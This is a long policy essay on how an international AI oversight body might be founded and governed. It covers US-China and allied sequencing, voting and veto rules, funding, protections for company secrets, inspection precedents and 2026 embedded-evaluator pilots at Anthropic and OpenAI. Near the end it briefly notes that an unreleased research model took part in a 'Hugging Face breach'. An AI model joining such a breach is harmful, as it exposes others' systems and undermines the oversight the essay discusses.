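Proposals for an AI agreement differ on who should start it. The most demanding proposal that starts with the United States and China comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. Under its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a coalition led by the two countries would halt progress towards such systems.

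The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. It would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring. Members would also have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. Because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, the draft would also restrict some kinds of research.

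The argument for starting with the United States and China is that they have most of the compute, so other countries would have limited means to undermine a deal between them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for starting with two powers. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts, leaving the article on inspections blank because they couldn't agree on it. Other countries then won promises of peaceful nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament, and almost every state eventually joined.

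India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it saw the treaty as a permanent privilege for countries that already had the bomb, and China stayed out until 1992 for similar reasons. An AI agreement written by the United States and China could cause the same resentment. A health minister in another country, for example, might find that the two governments had decided what counts as a dangerous model without considering drug doses.

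MIRI's draft asks for far more than either government has accepted, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two countries to start by exchanging technical practices without negotiating anything. They would limit the talks to shared problems such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and unreliable systems, and exclude export controls, open-source policy and American access to models. They also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, and cite the 2024 Geneva meeting, which stalled.

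An exchange of practices has a better chance of surviving the next trade dispute, but it may never lead to anything more, because neither side would have promised to do anything. Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American think tank, also expects cooperation to begin with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and warns that distrust could hold back even that.

### Should America's allies go first?

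A second group of writers wants the United States and its allies to set the terms and bring China in later. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described such a plan in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, delay its rivals' access to them and build a clear lead in AI. It would use that lead to gain military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei compares the offer to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program.

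Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He proposed offering China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win, because China would then have the most to gain from accepting.

The plan has two advantages. Allies already share intelligence and could trust each other with test results. Together they also control most of the machines needed to make advanced chips, and could offer or withhold access to them.

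Its weak point is the period before China receives an offer. China has said for years that it objects to exclusive groups, and a coalition that openly sought military superiority would give it a strong reason to catch up instead of waiting. China could also try to make the offer worthless. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought it was "many years behind", but access to American chips will become less valuable as that gap closes.

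It is also unclear why the leader would accept oversight once it had won. A coalition that restrained only its rivals would be an export-control group, and the allies might dislike it almost as much as China does. To count as oversight, the coalition would have to let its members inspect American laboratories from the start. Those inspections would also be the best evidence it could give China that the rules were not meant only to hold it back.

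The Soviet case partly supports this sequence, since the eight-country draft brought the Soviet Union into negotiations. But those eight countries were offering to share technology, not trying to win an arms race through the agency, and they let the Soviet Union change the text.

### Should the UN go first?

The third approach starts with a body open to every state and adds powers later. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. His High-Level Advisory Body considered one in 2024 but did not recommend creating it yet. It proposed the scientific panel and the global dialogue instead. China's stated support for a UN institution fits this approach.

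If the body starts at the UN, the 118 countries left out of earlier initiatives get a voice before the important choices are made, and it shares the UN's legal protection. The first stage has already happened, despite American opposition.

The problem lies in the second stage, when every added power would confirm the American fear of drift. The more successful the panel was, the harder the United States might fight any extension. If the other members went ahead regardless, their agency would have no access to most frontier laboratories. Trying too hard to keep every member could instead leave them with an agency that required nothing of anyone.

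These sequences suit different jobs, so the choice between them is less stark than their supporters suggest. Scientific work can start at the UN, and already has. Allies can test each other's models now, while a system for the United States and China to warn each other of accidents has to begin with those two countries. Only a binding limit on frontier training forces a choice between the sequences, and in that case a US-China core looks hard to avoid.

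These efforts then need to be compatible enough to join later. For instance, if the United States and China used the UN panel's definition of a serious incident in their private channel, other countries could adopt the same definition and eventually ask to receive the alerts. If each group invents its own terms, the groups will have to negotiate them again before they can join their efforts.

### What each power would need

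The United States would first need a limit on the body's mandate. A treaty can address Kratsios's worry about the mandate drifting by listing exactly what inspectors may check and requiring each member's consent to add anything. The list would soon be out of date. To partly remedy this, the treaty could let the body's scientists propose additions every year and require governments to reply in public.

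The United States would also need good evidence that China was keeping its commitments. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that a White House memo by Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI. A government that believes this won't rely on Chinese declarations, and it will fear that inspectors might steal more. But inspection is one of the few ways it could get a reliable view of Chinese laboratories. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's inspectors in return for similar access in 1987, when they banned a whole class of missiles. From 1988, each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, in Utah and in the Russian town of Votkinsk.

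A commercial incentive might also help. If passing one recognised set of tests let an American company sell in fifty countries, the company would have a reason to urge the US government to support the body. The incentive would be weaker for a company that already sells in all fifty without being tested.

China would need to know that the rules wouldn't fix it in second place. Whether they would depends on how negotiators write the limit on compute. Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15, in line with their estimated shares. If both cut their total by half, the United States keeps its five-to-one lead, which China would have trouble accepting. If both accept a ceiling of 10 units, they become equal, but the United States gives up 65 units and China only 5, and no American president could win support for that at home.

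Fixed ratios have a poor record. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of large warships for every five that the United States and Britain were each allowed. Many Japanese officers saw this as an insult, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. MIRI's draft would avoid a ratio by capping the size of each training run at the same level for the United States and China. The United States would still have more computers for serving customers, and China could accept the cap without formally accepting a lower rank.

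China would probably also ask for looser chip controls, which MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out of the talks. They are likely right about the first few meetings, but in a negotiation over binding limits, China seems unlikely to give up the chance to catch up without getting something in return. The United States could respond by asking China to stop publishing the weights of its most dangerous models, which would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones. Each demand is unacceptable by itself, but the two might be easier to accept as a trade.

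The United States could accept some of what China wants without giving up much. A body with a formal link to the UN, inspectors from several countries and membership open to any political system would address most of China's complaints about exclusive groups. The United States might object to the UN link on principle, but the body could follow the model of the IAEA, which reports to the General Assembly without taking orders from it.

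The hardest assurance to give China is that an American promise would last. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and a later president may still abandon it. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, three years after agreeing to it, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. China would therefore want an agreement that it could leave quickly without having fallen far behind, such as a pause in training that either side could end at short notice. The United States, which doubts Chinese promises for other reasons, might well want the same option.

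## How can great powers belong without controlling the body?

A great power can do without an international body more easily than most members can, so founders often offer it something extra to join, such as a veto, a reserved seat or more votes. But each privilege gives other countries a reason to think the body works for that power. Suppose the company in the clinic case is American and the United States can veto the inspectors' findings. If the inspectors then clear the corrected model, the health minister can't tell whether the model is safe or the inspectors dropped a bad finding because they knew the United States would veto it.

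China's experience with international financial institutions shows how founders can give a great power too little say or too much. China produced 17.7% of the world's economic output in 2024 but has only about 6% of the votes at the IMF. Its dissatisfaction is widely seen as one reason it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). China holds 26.4% of the votes at that bank, so it can block the most important decisions alone, because they need three-quarters of the votes. In 2023 the bank's communications director, a Canadian, resigned and said that the Chinese Communist Party dominated it. The bank denied this, but Canada suspended its participation.

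### Formal rules and informal influence

Voting shares reveal only part of a country's power. Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, argues that international organisations have formal rules about who proposes and who votes, and informal rules that let the strongest member take temporary control when it badly wants something. Other members accept this as long as it is rare, because it gives the strongest member a reason to stay.

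Stone tested the idea on the conditions that the IMF attaches to its loans, such as limits on government borrowing. He counted how many of 19 types of condition applied to each of 96 countries with IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002, and found an average of six. He found no sign that IMF staff imposed the most conditions on the countries that most needed money, as they would have done if they simply wanted more power. American influence reduced the number of conditions only for countries that mattered to the United States and were in serious trouble. In ordinary cases the staff set the terms and adapted them to local politics.

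The United States had only about 17% of the IMF's votes at the time, but it didn't need more because the board almost always approved loans unanimously and could not amend them. The important decisions came earlier, while staff were negotiating the loans. Most board members never saw the key negotiating documents, but the American member routinely interviewed the staff who led missions to Latin America, both before and after they went. Senior US Treasury officials were also closely involved in the loans to Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. The IMF's confidentiality rules therefore shut out most governments and increased the advantage of the United States, which had the best connections.

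The loan data are indirect evidence, since they can't show who asked for what. But the same thing could easily happen in an AI body with equal votes. Companies will insist on confidentiality, so few members will see the evidence, and American officials will often know more about an American model than the inspectors do. The body could reduce this advantage by giving all members the same information at the same time and keeping a public record of every contact between its inspectors and a government.

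China has also been accused of using informal pressure. The Congressional Research Service lists allegations that Chinese officials pressed World Bank staff to improve China's rating in one of the bank's main publications.

Stone also expects governments to hand over less authority when their interests are in lasting conflict, because they fear that a rival will capture the organisation. He thinks this is why the World Trade Organization (WTO) has less freedom than the IMF. The rivalry between the United States and China over AI looks like such a conflict.

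### Who can pass a decision, and who can block it?

Formal rules still matter, because they decide what happens when no great power intervenes.

| Rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote (UN General Assembly) | A majority of those voting, or two-thirds on important questions | No single state |
| Weighted votes (the IMF's major decisions) | Members with 85% of all votes | The United States alone, with about 16.5% |
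| Permanent-member veto (UN Security Council) | Nine of the 15 members, if no permanent member objects | Any of the five permanent members |
| Reserved seats (the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency) | Usually a majority of those voting, on a board of 35 | No single state |
| Double majority (Council of the EU) | 55% of member states, with 65% of the EU's population | Usually at least four states with more than 35% of the population |

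The United States has let its share of IMF votes fall over the years so that new members could join, but it has kept its veto. Members raised the threshold for major decisions from 80% to 85% as the American share fell towards 20%. A higher threshold also means that the United States needs many more allies to pass a major decision. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research by Dennis Leech, who found that American voting power falls steeply as the required majority rises.

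A veto is most damaging when the decision is about the country that holds it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

The International Atomic Energy Agency gives great powers a seat without a veto. Each year the outgoing board reserves places, usually 13, for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, with some allowance for region. A conference of all members elects the other 22. The United States and China can count on a place, but each has one vote, like every other board member. In June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to three, although China and Russia voted against. An AI body could reserve seats for the countries most advanced in AI and review the list every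 year.

### Thirty members and a hundred votes

Suppose an AI body has a board of 30 members who share 100 weighted votes. The United States has 35 votes and China has 23, so together they hold a majority. The other 28 members have 1.5 each, or 42 in total. The table shows what the two great powers could do under five rules.

| Rule | Can the two powers pass a decision by themselves? | Can either one block alone? | Can the other 28 pass a decision that both oppose? |
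|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote: at least 16 members | No, they need 14 others | No | Yes |
| Weighted majority: more than 50 votes | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted votes: at least 85 | No, they need 18 others | Yes | No |
| At least 16 members, with a veto for both powers | No, they need 14 others | Yes | No |
| Double majority: at least 16 members and more than 50 votes | No, they need 14 others | No | No |

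The answer to all three questions is no only under the double majority. Under that rule, neither government could protect its own company without help. If the board had to vote on the finding against the American company, China and 19 other members could pass it over American opposition with 51.5 votes. The United States and 15 others could pass a finding against a Chinese company with 57.5 votes.

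Together, though, the United States and China could block findings against developers in both countries. If American and Chinese developers had all skipped the same safety test and neither government wanted this known, the other 28 members could not pass a finding. The board could address this by having the inspectors publish every finding unless a double majority votes to stop them. The two powers would then need 14 other members to suppress a finding.

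The founders would also have to cap each member's voting weight well below 50 of the 100 votes. If the weights followed each country's share of compute, the United States would have about 75 votes and could block anything that needed a double majority.

### Removing the director

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gives no member a veto, but the United States still got its director-general removed in 2002. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the organisation since 1997, and its members had re-elected him by acclamation in 2000. In early 2002 the US government asked him to resign, accusing him of managing money badly and seeking roles for the OPCW that were outside its remit. Bustani blamed the organisation's shortage of money on a budget that he said the United States had imposed.

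He later said the reason for his removal was that Iraq had shown interest in joining the chemical weapons treaty, and his inspectors were planning a visit while the US government was moving towards war. Several officials involved confirmed his account, according to the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. John Bolton, the American official who had told him to go, maintained that the reason was incompetence.

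The United States first tried to remove Bustani through the organisation's executive council in March, where a motion of no confidence needed the support of two-thirds of all members. It failed, with 17 votes in favour, five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of all the treaty's members, where abstentions did not count. On 22 April the members dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the delegations present had voted to remove him. The United States paid 22% of the organisation's budget. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) quotes an OPCW official who said the United States had made implicit threats to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed.

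Bustani challenged his dismissal at the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision the tribunal could not review. The tribunal disagreed and set the dismissal aside in *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003. It reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and would give no protection if members could end it whenever they liked. It said grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body. The tribunal awarded Bustani his salary up to May 2005 and €50,000 in damages. He had not asked for his job back, and members had chosen his successor a year earlier (Gordon 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*).

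The ruling came too late to help the organisation, because every later director had already seen what could happen. An AI body could write the tribunal's conditions into its founding treaty, so that members could vote to dismiss a director only after an independent panel had found serious misconduct. Limiting directors to one non-renewable term would also help. Neither rule would stop a large contributor from threatening to withhold its dues.

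Whether a great power can remove the head of an international body also depends on other governments. Many European countries voted to remove Bustani. Three years later the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the atomic agency, who had disputed US claims about Iraq. It found too little support, even among its allies, and gave up.

### Leaving the seats empty

The WTO protected its rulings from vetoes but not the appointment of the people who made them. Since 1995, a ruling in a trade dispute has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so no government can veto a ruling against itself. But all governments had to agree on each appointment to the seven-member Appellate Body, which heard appeals, so any one government could keep a seat empty.

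In 2016 the United States refused to reappoint a South Korean member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. Each appeal had to be heard by three members, but by 11 December 2019 only one was left, and that member's term ended a year later. President Biden kept the block in place. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body with no members, which stops the ruling from taking effect.

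The US government had real complaints. It said that the Appellate Body regularly missed its deadlines and created obligations that members had never agreed to, and some other governments shared parts of this criticism. But the block stopped every appeal, including those unrelated to these complaints.

The WTO panels that first hear each dispute are still working. If the two sides can't agree on panelists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to choose them. An AI body could use a similar default for its inspectors and appeal judges. Members would approve a long list of qualified people in advance, and if they missed the deadline for filling a seat, it would go to someone drawn by lot from the list. A great power might fear that the draw would pick someone it distrusted, so each member could be allowed to strike a few names.

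Other governments have partly repaired the damage. In 2020 the EU, China and several other members set up an appeal system for disputes among themselves. The system works, but the United States has not joined.

### Taking the money away

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them. They include the climate panel (IPCC), its biodiversity counterpart (IPBES), the renewable energy agency (IRENA) and the United Nations University, whose staff helped to draft the UN AI Panel's first report. Neither that panel nor the Global Dialogue is on the list. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that many such organisations "actively seek to constrain American sovereignty", according to The Jerusalem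 Post.

The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026, after a year's notice, and announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO. These are two of the best-known departures, but neither is among the 66.

The WHO has lost its largest donor, the United States. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026) reports that the WHO cut its 2026–27 budget by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and that 2,371 of the 9,401 people who worked there at the start of 2025 have left. In May 2025, China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later there was no public record of any payment. Even if China paid in full, $100 million a year would cover less than a fifth of the cut.

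A country can also harm an international body by remaining a member but not paying its dues. The United States owed $1.31 billion to the UN's regular budget at the end of September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). The UN had already cut that budget by 15% for the year and its staffing by 19%. In April, the US government reportedly told other members that it would pay a large part of its debt if the UN changed its pensions and cut senior posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

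The OPCW is also in trouble again. It is missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States has not paid, and may have to pause the destruction of banned weapons in Syria, according to Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. Doing work that the United States values gives an agency limited protection against losing funds. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, writes that the State Department had identified two weapons-verification agencies as directly advancing American security before the government reportedly limited their funding.

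### Would a cap and a reserve help?

One remedy is to cap each country's share of the budget. In 1985 the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, proposed that no country should pay more than 10% of the UN's budget, so that the UN would depend less on any single member. Members didn't adopt the idea, and today the United States is charged 22% of the regular budget and China 20%.

A cap on each member's share of the budget works best with a reserve fund. Suppose an AI body keeps a reserve worth 30% of its annual budget. If a member that pays 22% of the budget stops paying, the reserve covers the gap for about 16 months. If that member's share were capped at 10%, the reserve would cover the gap for three years. If the United States and China both stopped paying, the reserve would last less than nine months at their current UN shares and 18 months with the cap.

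If the United States and China were each capped at 10% of the budget, the other members would have to pay 80% instead of 58%, raising their bills by more than a third. Members could afford this for a scientific panel, but it would be much harder for a body that needs a lot of compute to test frontier models.

The rules on reserves also need care. For years the UN had to credit unspent money back to its members, even when it was unspent only because their dues had arrived late. In June 2026 the General Assembly changed its financial rules to ease the cash shortage temporarily.

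A reserve can keep the body going during a quarrel, but it can't replace a member that has left for good. Exit rules are also hard to enforce. When the United States joined the WHO, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided it paid what it owed for that year. It gave notice but left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. WAICO's agreement has a similar rule.

### Evidence that no single state can withhold

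A great power can also control a body that depends on it for evidence, even without using a vote or threat. Before the Iraq war, the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's experts checked them against other records, and in March 2003 it told the Security Council that they were not authentic. If it couldn't have checked them, it would have had to repeat the American claim or ignore it.

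An AI body would therefore want several sources for anything important, such as the clinics' own reports and tests run through a customer account. It could also store copies of its evidence in several countries, so that no single host could cut off access to every copy.

The body would still need consent to access unreleased models, but it could require members to answer its requests by a deadline and could publish each refusal. A government that refused would have to explain why to the other members, though a refusal wouldn't prove that anything was wrong.

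### Would a great power join a body it couldn't control?

These protections might discourage great powers from joining. A government that can't influence a body has little reason to join it, and an AI body without the United States would have almost no access to unreleased frontier models. Stone's theory supports this concern, since it treats occasional American control as one of the concessions that keep the United States in the IMF.

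However, privileges often fail to persuade great powers to join or stay. In 1994 governments rewrote the rules of the UN's seabed mining authority, largely to satisfy the United States, and reserved a council seat for the world's largest economy. The US Senate never approved the treaty, and the seat is still empty. The United States could object to any line of the climate panel's summary for policymakers, but it still decided to leave.

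Great powers have also joined bodies that could rule against them. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency without a veto on its board, although the agency inspects very little inside their borders. The United States accepted automatic rulings at the WTO for more than twenty years, despite losing many cases, because it could use the same system against other countries. It turned against the system when it decided that the disadvantages had become too great.

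An AI body could give great powers reserved seats, a strong say over the budget and a veto on any new powers for the body. They would have no veto over who inspects a company, what the inspectors find or whether they publish it. The current US government would probably refuse even this, and China might too.

If the founders have to offer the great powers more, a right to delay findings would do less harm than a veto. A government could have 60 days to reply to a finding before the body published both together. The right would need an exception for urgent warnings, because the clinics could overdose many more children in 60 days.

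Any larger privilege should have an end date from the start. The five permanent members of the Security Council must all ratify any change to the UN Charter, so each can block the removal of its own veto. An AI body could instead let a privilege lapse after ten years unless a double majority renewed it.

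## What would make AI companies trust the body, and how can their influence be limited?

An international AI body would need companies to cooperate, because they have the models and the logs and employ most of the people who understand them. But inspectors who depend on a company's goodwill may be too lenient with it. The body therefore has to protect companies well enough that they open their records, without letting them control its findings.

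### What could a company lose by cooperating?

In the clinic case, the inspectors want the company's record of which version it served to each customer, its internal tests in the local language, and access to the model. A leak of the model's weights would be the worst, since anyone with a copy could run the model without paying to develop it.

Attackers have targeted evaluators. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, disclosed two incidents from that year. In March, somebody stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a lot of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

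The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access to a model's weights. Suppose each inspector who can copy the weights has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking them in a given year, through carelessness or for money. The chance of a leak that year is then about 1% with five such inspectors and almost 10% with 50.

Cooperating could also hurt the company in court. If one of its engineers had warned by email that the model mixed up units, the families' lawyers would want that email. The body's archives would be immune, but the company would still have its own copy, and the lawyers would learn from a published finding what to ask for. A company that worries about this may tell its engineers to stop putting warnings in writing.

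Competition law creates a different problem. Suppose five developers agree, at the body's suggestion, to hold back new models for 60 days of testing in less common languages. Customers would get the products later, and a competition authority could treat the agreement as a cartel. If only one developer accepts the delay, it avoids the antitrust problem, but its rivals get two months to sign up customers, such as hospitals, that were waiting for its model.

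| Risk to the company | Protection | What the protection leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody leaks weights or trade secrets | Confidentiality rules, such as testing on the company's own computers and penalties for leaks | Nobody can recall a model once it has leaked |
| Opponents use the evidence in court | Limits on use, so that courts can't rely on the body's findings in lawsuits for damages | Courts can still order the company to produce its own records |
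| Authorities treat cooperation between developers as a cartel | An exemption from competition law for safety work | Each country has to grant its own exemption |
| Rivals don't cooperate | Equal obligations for every developer of frontier AI | The obligations bind only companies in member countries |

Some of these protections have precedents in American law. Lawyers can't use the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, in lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue and prove the same facts in other ways. An AI body should copy both parts of this rule. Without the second part, a company could stop victims from using an embarrassing email in court by giving it to the inspectors.

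The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, but did not exempt price fixing or dividing up markets. An exemption for AI safety would need a similar limit, and would also have to cover agreed delays, which are harder to distinguish from ordinary collusion than information sharing is.

### How chemical companies came to accept inspectors

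The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, is the best precedent for inspecting an industry with valuable secrets. Many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons, so the negotiators knew that inspectors would have to visit civilian factories. Iraq had built its chemical arsenal in the 1980s partly with supplies from Western companies, and the industry wanted to avoid another such scandal. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, chemical companies from many countries publicly backed a ban.

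Industry associations then advised the negotiators, and governments held dozens of trial inspections at factories and military sites. The trials showed companies what a trained visitor could learn by walking around a plant, while there was still time to change the rules.

The treaty has a separate annex on confidentiality. The inspecting organisation may ask only for the information it needs, and its staff may see a sensitive document only if their work requires it. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The director-general can punish someone who leaks and, in serious cases, waive that person's immunity so a court can try them. But the organisation itself is not liable for leaks by its staff. The US Congress partly filled this gap for American companies in 1998 by letting them seek damages from the US government for harm that inspectors cause. An AI treaty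 could require every member to do the same, since companies may be more likely to believe a promise of compensation if they can enforce it at home.

Inspectors also work under a procedure called managed access, which lets them see enough to check compliance while protecting the site's secrets. During a "challenge" inspection, which one member can demand at short notice if it suspects another of cheating, the host may clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned or controlled substance is present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

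Managed access could work for the clinic model too. The weights would stay on the company's computers, and the inspectors would enter questions about children's doses and take away only the answers. They could check which version was running with a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The company would register a hash for every version it released. If a server was still running the withdrawn version, its hash would match the one registered for that version. But a slightly altered copy would have a new hash and the same fault, so the inspectors would still need to ask the questions about doses.

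The organisation inspects about 240 industrial sites in a normal year, so managed access is already used in practice. The hardest version, the challenge inspection, had not been tested in a real case by 2025 because no member had requested one.

### Why American drug makers opposed a similar system

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add one, and by spring 2001 they had a complete draft. Under the draft, countries would have declared their relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited some of them at random and could have investigated suspected violations. The American drug makers' association opposed the random visits and would accept inspections only where somebody had evidence of a violation. In July 2001 the US government rejected the draft, saying it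 would endanger national security and business secrets without catching cheats, and the negotiations collapsed.

Inspections put different secrets at risk in the chemical and drug industries. Chemical inspectors mostly look for large amounts of known substances, and a company can often show what it makes without revealing how. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a living strain of microbe, which a competitor could grow from a tiny sample. Model weights are more like the microbe, since a stolen copy works as well as the original.

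A clean inspection was also less useful to a drug maker, because it could rarely prove the company's innocence. Vaccine plants and weapons plants can use much of the same equipment, and a cheat could destroy a small stock of germs before inspectors arrived and regrow it from a vial afterwards. Yet a visit could still start a rumour that ruined the company.

Chemical companies had a commercial reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, because its members had to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members from 2000. The American industry's association estimated that its companies could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and it lobbied the Senate to ratify. Drug makers, by contrast, would not lose sales if the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention failed.

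Drug companies also had less experience with inspections, and some of that experience was bad. In 1994, Pfizer let Russian officials visit two of its American sites under a separate agreement, and the visits made the industry warier.

The drug makers may not have been decisive, though. The new Bush administration distrusted arms-control treaties in general, and the government had its own secret biodefence work to protect. We can't tell from two cases which cause mattered most. But better confidentiality rules alone would probably not have saved the protocol, since the draft already gave host governments wide discretion over what visitors could see.

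Like drug makers, AI developers have secrets that are easy to copy. Inspectors may also find it hard to tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one. The body's founders could still do what helped win over chemical companies. They could hold years of trial inspections that the industry helps design, and make it harder for those who stay out to enter the market.

### What pilots report when nobody punishes them

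Inspectors find only what they look for, so an oversight body would also want people to report problems themselves. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

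The US aviation regulator started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year it handed the job to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's analysts read each report, call the sender if they need more detail, and remove identifying information before adding the report to a public database.

Pilots also get limited immunity. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the regulator may still record the violation. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. Because reporting is voluntary, these numbers don't measure how often mistakes happen, but they show that people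 will admit to many of them.

Under similar rules, a nurse who noticed a wrong dose before giving it, or an engineer who saw the same error in a test, could report it safely. The immunity wouldn't protect the company once children had died. Hiding who sent a report would be harder than in aviation, because an engineer's account of a training run might fit only one or two developers. The body would also have to separate the staff who collect reports from those who make findings against companies, or it would repeat the aviation regulator's mistake of 1975.

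### What AI companies accept now

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Apollo, whose business is evaluating models, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

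Companies have moved some way towards this in 2026. Four of them gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. In October Anthropic went further by giving six METR employees desks, equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI agreed to admit "embedded assessors" from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

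The terms differ between companies, and between evaluators at the same company. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models and selected evaluations, for six weeks | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, for four months |
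| What the company may have removed | Information in categories set in advance; Anthropic decides what falls into them | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
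| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal models could matter most, because an unreleased research model took part in the Hugging Face breach. If Transluce found the same fault in another such model, it could not tell the public. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. That committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but belongs to the organisation under assessment.

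OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot falls short of that promise, but he is glad it exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start one. Many safety researchers agree that it falls short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's and hopes for more in a second assessment in early 2027.

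Anthropic's terms look more generous but still leave outsiders little to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers.

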